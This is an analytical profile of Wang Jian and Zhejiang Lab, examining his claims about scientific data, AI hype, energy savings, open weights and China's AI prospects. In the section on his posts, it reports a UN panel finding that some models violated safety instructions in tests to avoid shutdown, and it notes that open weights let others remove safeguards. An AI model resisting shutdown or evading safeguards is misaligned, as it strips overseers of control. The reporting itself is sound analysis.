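### What the laboratory has built

Zhejiang Lab's main attempt is the 021 model (short for "zero to one"), which has 236 billion parameters, according to 江. The laboratory has also gathered more than 2,000 scientific datasets. Neither 江's article nor Wang's speech includes a test score for the model or the comparison with a language model of the same size that Wang would need to support his argument.

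Wang gave the example of Sebastian Pios, a researcher at the laboratory, who was using an AI model to predict the boiling points of several molecules when its results disagreed with a 75-year-old reference database. Pios assumed the model was wrong, but when he checked the original literature, he found that the error was in the database. Wang compared this to Kepler, who discovered the elliptical orbits of the planets in Tycho Brahe's old observations. Pios's case is a good example of AI finding an error in old data, but we can learn little from it about raw signals, because a boiling point is a single number that fits easily into text.

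In the other example, researchers used the 021 model to design materials for solid electrolytes, which carry charge inside some batteries. The model drew suggestions from physics, biology and astronomy. Wang said this made generating designs more efficient, but added that it was not scientific research in the true sense and was more like free exploration. His description is fair, and the example doesn't test his main claim.

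The laboratory's specialized models have produced more results. 江 reports that GeoGPT, a model for the earth sciences, has served more than 60,000 scientists in 145 countries and regions. The laboratory and Nanjing University used it to build OneStrata, which puts rock layers and fossils from around the world on one timeline. The last animals of a dying species are very unlikely to leave fossils, so the youngest known fossil is usually older than the extinction. According to 何, the team hopes to combine records from many places to date extinctions to within tens of thousands of years instead of about a million. If it succeeds, that will be a scientific gain from data outside ordinary text. But OneStrata and Genos each work within one field, so they support Wang's view that scientific data are valuable but don't show that all the sciences belong in one model.

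Others in China share at least the first view. In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' library and nearly 100 research institutions unveiled a national store of scientific data for AI. According to China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026), they named it Aocang, after the largest state granary of the Qin dynasty. The name suggests that they, like Wang, think of data as grain.

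### The iPhone moment and the other 90%

Wang criticizes slogans about AI more than AI itself. When Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called ChatGPT the "iPhone moment" of artificial intelligence, Wang was excited at first but then could not work out what it meant. In the speech translated by Geopolitechs, he said the phrase combined ChatGPT, artificial intelligence and the iPhone when nobody had made clear what any of them was. For instance, people say the App Store made the iPhone important, but the first iPhone didn't have one.

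He preferred another slogan, which called AlphaFold 2 the "ImageNet moment" of biology. It is the better slogan because people can check it. In both cases, a new system entered an established contest and beat the other entries by a wide margin.

Wang doubts the timetable for AI more than the technology. In July 2024 he said that GPT's potential was far from fully explored. In September 2026 he told 丁 and colleagues the story of Herbert Simon, who promised a decade of AI that did not come, and ended it by saying that if AI was a real revolution, he was willing to wait ten more years.

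The same distinction helps explain his most quoted remark about hype. He told Bloomberg in July 2025 that "probably 90% of the AI people are talking about" will go away in five or ten years, because it is not the essence of the technology. TheFly paraphrased this as nine-tenths of the technology and services that had appeared since ChatGPT, which is more definite than what he said. It also printed his next sentence, that this was "not bad" and helped people to explore. In the 1890s companies sold electric belts and corsets as cures for almost everything, and those products disappeared while electricity remained. Wang's prediction is reasonable if he means something similar, but nobody will be able to check the 90% figure in 2035 because "the AI people are talking about" can't be counted.

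He also rejected the idea that AI will advance in stages to artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most tasks, and then to superintelligence, which would surpass them. He called these categories misleading. Eddie Wu uses almost exactly those stages. In November 2025 he described three stages of AI that end in superintelligence and need vast computing power, according to *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025). Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, had warned of a possible bubble shortly after the company announced its $53 billion spending plan, Fortune (2025) reported. So the company's leaders share some of Wang's worry about hype, but they are spending as if the more ambitious forecasts were right.

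In September 2026, ifeng (2026) published a speech by Wang under a headline that made a still stronger claim, that the AI world had collectively gone astray. The headline is the publisher's, and the claim is probably not Wang's. In the speech, he complained more mildly that people talk endlessly about AI for things as small as a smart speaker, while few discuss how it could help a city.

### One unit in, ten units out

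That speech, at the Inclusion Conference on September 10, 2026, was about natural resources. Wang asked whether people could live well on 10% of the resources they each use today, a question he had first posed for City Brain. Someone in the audience asked whether AI would create an energy problem of its own. He replied that for every kilowatt-hour put into AI, the world might save ten elsewhere, according to 智东西's report (2026).

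In the speech, he gave examples of how much people waste. Ireland's water pipes lost more than 45% of their water in 2018 and, by his figures, still lost a quarter in 2023. The national water company put the 2023 figure at about 37% and was aiming for 25% by 2030. Two Chinese nuclear plants of similar output differed by 60% to 70% in the amount of cement they needed. A British household used 17 cans of water a day and one in eastern Ethiopia used two, and Wang wondered whether six might be enough.

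None of these examples measures a saving made by AI. Better engineering explains the difference in cement. AI may help to find a leak in a pipe, but workers still have to dig up the road to repair it. The examples show that a lot can be saved, but not how much of it AI can save or how much electricity it would use to do so.

For some tasks, ten to one is quite believable. In 2016 DeepMind reported that a system of neural networks had cut the electricity used for cooling in Google's data centers by up to 40%, and such a system needs little power to run. It is much harder to believe for AI as a whole. TechNode reported that Alibaba was aiming for 20 gigawatts of cloud data centers by 2032. If they ran at full power all year and did nothing but AI, they would use

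20 gigawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 175 billion kilowatt-hours.

At a ratio of ten to one, a single company's data centers would have to save 1,750 billion kilowatt-hours elsewhere, about a sixth of all the electricity China used in 2025. Most of their work would be tasks like answering letters about sofas, which save very little electricity.

AI could also reach a better ratio by using less itself. In 陈's report, Wang supports his forecast that a task might need a tenth of today's tokens only with a comparison to light bulbs, and gives no measurements. In June 2026 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence introduced a personal agent that the academy said cut token costs by 30%, according to 郑 (2026), in *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期*. Six such cuts in a row would leave about 12% of the original cost, and a seventh would leave about 8%. That is possible within a few years, given how fast the field moves.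 But developers have also been making models reason longer before they answer because this improves the answers, and it uses more tokens for each task.

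## What future does he see for AI in China, and what does he say about its risks?

Wang said in March 2024 that AI would either let China's cloud industry catch up or leave it further behind. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 66% of the world's cloud revenue in the last quarter of 2023, according to 中国电子报, while Alibaba came fourth with 4%. Wang thought this was a pity because China had not started late. He said Alibaba Cloud was already serving customers on a large scale when Microsoft was still looking for a way into the business.

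He blamed the home market, which had matured too slowly. Much of what Chinese companies called cloud computing was in his view nothing of the kind, hence his rough estimate that only 20% to 30% of servers ran as a real cloud service. Market shares fit his explanation. The research firm Canalys estimated that Alibaba Cloud had about 39% of Chinese cloud spending at the time, and that China had about 12% of the world's:

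0.39 × 0.12 ≈ 0.047

A company could therefore lead comfortably in China and still have less than 5% of the world market. Alibaba was hurt more by how little Chinese customers spent on the cloud than by losing them to rivals.

Since then, China has come much closer to the United States in AI models than in the machines that Wang was worried about. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body to which Wang belongs, reported that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35. But the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%, though China's figure is probably too low because its companies may have undisclosed clusters and also rent chips abroad. In early 2026, five American companies were making capital investments at a rate of about $650 billion a year, or $130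 billion each on average. Alibaba's plan for 380 billion yuan over three years comes to about $18 billion a year.

### Small teams and a crowded market

Wang's optimism about China rests partly on its small companies. In May 2025 he told an audience in Macao that DeepSeek and Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, had disproved the belief that only large companies could drive AI. Chen quoted him as saying, "Overlooked small teams can actually achieve breakthroughs." Wang thought it natural that they had been overlooked, because a technology that everyone recognizes from the beginning isn't disruptive. He said semiconductors took about 30 years to become a core industry.

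This is little help to anyone choosing which small team to back, since most overlooked teams never make a breakthrough. DeepSeek was also small only in its staff. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale. DeepSeek better fits Wang's point about OpenAI, that an unusual kind of owner may pay for research that ordinary investors would not.

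That July he told Bloomberg that "healthy competition" was helping Chinese companies bring AI products to market quickly, according to AllMind AI's *Alibaba Cloud Founder on China's AI Future*. This is an automated summary, so the phrase may not be exact. But *Wang Jian* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, similarly paraphrases him as saying that China's market is a test bed where companies can soon learn whether a new technology has any value.

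The furniture retailer has certainly gained from this competition. In May 2024 Alibaba cut the price of one of its Qwen models by 97%, within weeks of cuts by DeepSeek and ByteDance. The benefit to sellers is less clear. By 2025 the Chinese government was campaigning against what it called "involution", in which rivals cut prices until hardly anyone makes money. Very low prices encourage people to build applications, which Wang wants, but they also leave the companies that make the models less money to train the next one.

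### Giving away the electricity

Many Chinese developers go further and publish their models' weights. Wang defended the practice in March 2026, during the annual session of China's political advisory body, in an interview published as China Daily's *Chinese AI expert urges focus on global impact over AI rivalry* (2026). He acknowledged that "open source" is usually the wrong name and that "open weights" is more accurate, but he considered publishing weights a greater commitment than publishing software. He reasoned that the creativity behind code is priceless but uses few physical resources, while a developer who publishes weights gives away "the computing power, and even the electricity, that has been consumed behind it".

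He concluded from this that people should care less about who wins the race between China and the United States than about which country's AI contributes more to the world. He believed that China could contribute the most, especially to developing countries, because of its openness.

The amount of electricity is considerable. Meta reported that it took 7 million hours of chip time to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an American open-weights model, on chips that draw up to 700 watts each:

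7,000,000 hours × 0.7 kilowatts = 4.9 million kilowatt-hours

Anyone who downloads the model avoids using another 4.9 million kilowatt-hours to train it. But they get only the trained model. The retailer can't reuse that electricity to train a model that predicts when sofas will arrive. Nor does each download save the world 4.9 million kilowatt-hours, because most people who download a model would never have trained one.

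They also need compute to run it. The Chinese developer Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At half a byte per parameter, it needs 1,500 gigabytes of memory. A company would need 19 chips with 80 gigabytes each just to hold the model.

The retailer would do better to pay by the token. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives Moonshot's prices as $2 per million tokens for what the model reads and $10 per million for what it writes. The retailer's thousand letters a day contain 300,000 tokens, and the replies 200,000:

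0.3 × $2 + 0.2 × $10 = $2.60 a day

OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.1 Sol, which has closed weights, so at launch the retailer saved nothing by choosing the more open developer. It may save money later, because other cloud companies can run published weights and charge less than Moonshot.

Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models and sells the compute to run them. To use Wang's analogy, a power company that gives away motors can expect to sell more electricity. The models are no less useful to the people who receive them, but "contribution" doesn't fully explain why companies publish weights. Alibaba has also kept some of its best models closed, including Qwen3-Max, its largest when it appeared in September 2025.

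Wang's own argument about data raises a more serious difficulty. The UN panel notes that people can adapt an open-weights model but can't reproduce it, because the developer usually keeps the training data. Wang argued later in 2026 that the next breakthrough depends on scientific data. If he is right, a developer that publishes only weights is sharing the result of compute it has already used while keeping the data that matters most for the next model.

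His standard of contribution doesn't clearly favor China either. According to the panel, AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and more than 3 million researchers use them. Few AI systems have contributed as much to science, and AlphaFold came from a Google-owned laboratory.

### Three months behind

The value of an open-weights model depends on how good it is, so the race still matters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag by taking its benchmark score and finding how long ago a closed model first reached it. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

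Kimi had been even closer at its launch. Willison reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, two more than GPT-6 Astra and three fewer than Claude Opus 5.5. These comparisons depend on benchmarks, and the UN panel warns that a model may have memorized the answers to public tests during training. But on both measures, the best open-weight models are months behind rather than years.

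A delay of three months hardly matters to most users. A model that answers letters about sofas well in September will still do so in December, so Wang's relative lack of interest in the race seems right for them. The delay matters more to a bank whose attackers can use the newest model before the bank has anything as good.

### The posts he holds

Wang has two official roles in AI governance. On November 20, 2024, the World Internet Conference's new AI committee elected him as its head. *China Daily* gives his title as chief chairman, while *Wuzhen Summit* (Jiang and Cao, 2024) gives it as chief expert. The committee has more than 170 members and works on standards, industry development, and AI safety and governance.

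The committee includes foreign experts such as the British computer scientist Wendy Hall, but it isn't independent of the Chinese government. The head of China's internet regulator chairs the conference, and Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab helped to found it. Jiang and Cao report that the regulator expects the committee to promote China's perspective on how to govern AI. According to China Daily's paraphrase, Wang spoke at the committee's first meeting about bringing together expertise for a shared and prosperous digital future. The paraphrase doesn't show which rules he would support.

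The UN panel is meant to be more independent. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 to three-year terms. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel, and the UN's *Panel Members* lists Wang as one of two members from China.

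In its preliminary report, published on July 1, 2026, the panel found that developers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that some models had violated safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. These findings are not necessarily Wang's own opinions, because the report represents a broad consensus and the panel states that no member has to endorse every point.

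In September 2026 Wang told 丁 and colleagues that the report treated open-source AI as an important subject and mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, which he called Hangzhou's gift to the world. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) also says the panel named both when discussing how few organizations train frontier models. But neither appears in that section of the report or in its executive summary, so this part of Wang's description remains unconfirmed.

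He is right that the panel considers open models important, though it is more worried about them than he suggests. It thinks they benefit countries that depend on foreign technology, which can keep sensitive data at home and use a model its developer can't withdraw. For the same reason, the developer can do almost nothing to prevent misuse. Anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away without the developer seeing it. The panel wants this safety gap closed before open models become capable enough to threaten national infrastructure. In the March interview, as China Daily reports it, Wang talked about what openness gives the world but did not discuss these risks.

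### The telescope and the bicycle

At the Inclusion Conference in September 2026, an audience member asked Wang whether AI would eventually become conscious and replace humanity. He replied that AI will not, cannot and should not replace people, according to 智东西. 陈 adds that Wang wanted people to understand AI as "machine intelligence" rather than manufactured human intelligence. He compared it to the telescope, which people learned to use even though it reaches farther than the eye.

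These are three separate claims, and he gave the most support to the one about what AI should do. If it should extend human abilities, as he believes, then replacing people would be a poor use of it. The telescope comparison gives less support to his claim about what AI can do, because somebody has to point a telescope, whereas a company can give an AI agent a goal and let it choose the steps. His use of "cannot" is also hard to reconcile with his speech in Macao, where he criticized people for claiming "AI can't do this, AI can't do that."

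He seems to have been talking about humanity as a whole, not every job. In 智东西's account, he accepts that AI will take over some familiar work and suggests that people then ask what new abilities they might discover in themselves. The evidence on jobs is mixed so far. The UN panel cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but almost no effect in Denmark.

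In the speech, Wang praised young people for acting before they have calculated every risk. He said that someone who has worked out all the risks and possibilities is no longer young. He told a story about Wu Xiaofei, who had fitted a small jet engine to a bicycle, allowing it to reach about 60 kilometers an hour. Wang rode on it and learned only after it stopped that the bicycle had cost 100 yuan.

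The story is attractive partly because Wang was the person most likely to get hurt. When a developer releases a powerful model, much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it, and if the developer has published the weights, it can't take them back. Wang was encouraging young inventors and did not say that AI laboratories should skip safety tests. But he did offer the story as a way to think about AI, and its advice suits someone building a bicycle better than someone developing AI.

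In the same speech he said that he sometimes felt guilty, as someone who works in science and technology, because progress since 1950 had let people use natural resources without restraint. He discusses this danger more than any other. In the reported versions of this speech and the March interview, he does not give his views on misuse, regulation or how people might keep control of advanced AI. He came closest when asked about consciousness, but he rejected the premise of the question. He may well have views on these subjects that he leaves to the panel.

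### Andrew Yao's missing guarantee

Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and China's only Turing Award winner, has spoken much more directly about controlling AI. In July 2025 he said that artificial general intelligence was arriving faster than expected and that humanity must strengthen its safety governance (Jin, 2025, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). He noted that several experts expect AI to become smarter than people, which would make it hard to control.

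Yao's reason was that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. A programmer can prove that a well-designed sorting program will put any list of the retailer's customers in alphabetical order, but nobody can prove that a large model will never promise a customer a refund that the retailer doesn't offer. Testing the model on ten thousand old letters can't guarantee this either, because the next letter may be unlike any of them.

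Both men expect AI to improve people's lives. Yao thinks this depends on good safety governance, while Wang thinks people fear being replaced because they misunderstand what AI is. Yao's argument is stronger, because knowing that AI cannot replace people would require the kind of guarantee about its behavior that he says nobody has.

### Zhejiang Lab and the military

The New York Times reported on November 18, 2026 that Wang's own laboratory, Zhejiang Lab, had strong ties to China's military, and that its researchers had worked on automating cyberattacks and simulating war games. Stanciuc (2026) summarizes the findings in *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* for The Next Web, which had not verified them independently.

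The investigation was mainly about chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had bought more than $4 billion worth from Nvidia, and Alibaba was its main customer and backer. Five people told the newspaper that a Megaspeed subsidiary ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Malaysia. The newspaper could not establish whether any of Megaspeed's chips went from Alibaba to the laboratory.

Alibaba called the allegations "groundless" and denied doing any military work, according to Stanciuc. As she summarizes it, the denial is about Alibaba itself, so it could be true even if researchers at a laboratory that Alibaba helped found had done such work. Alibaba had made a similar denial in June, after the Pentagon put it on a list of firms that allegedly support China's military. Global Times' *Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms* (2026) quotes the company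 as saying that it was neither a Chinese military company nor part of any "military-civil fusion strategy". That statement came five months before the newspaper's report, so it was not a response to it.

Stanciuc describes Wang as the laboratory's director and a friend of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, but she attributes the work on cyberattacks and war games to the laboratory's researchers, not to him. He became director in July 2023, six years after the laboratory opened, so his responsibility for that work depends on when they did it.
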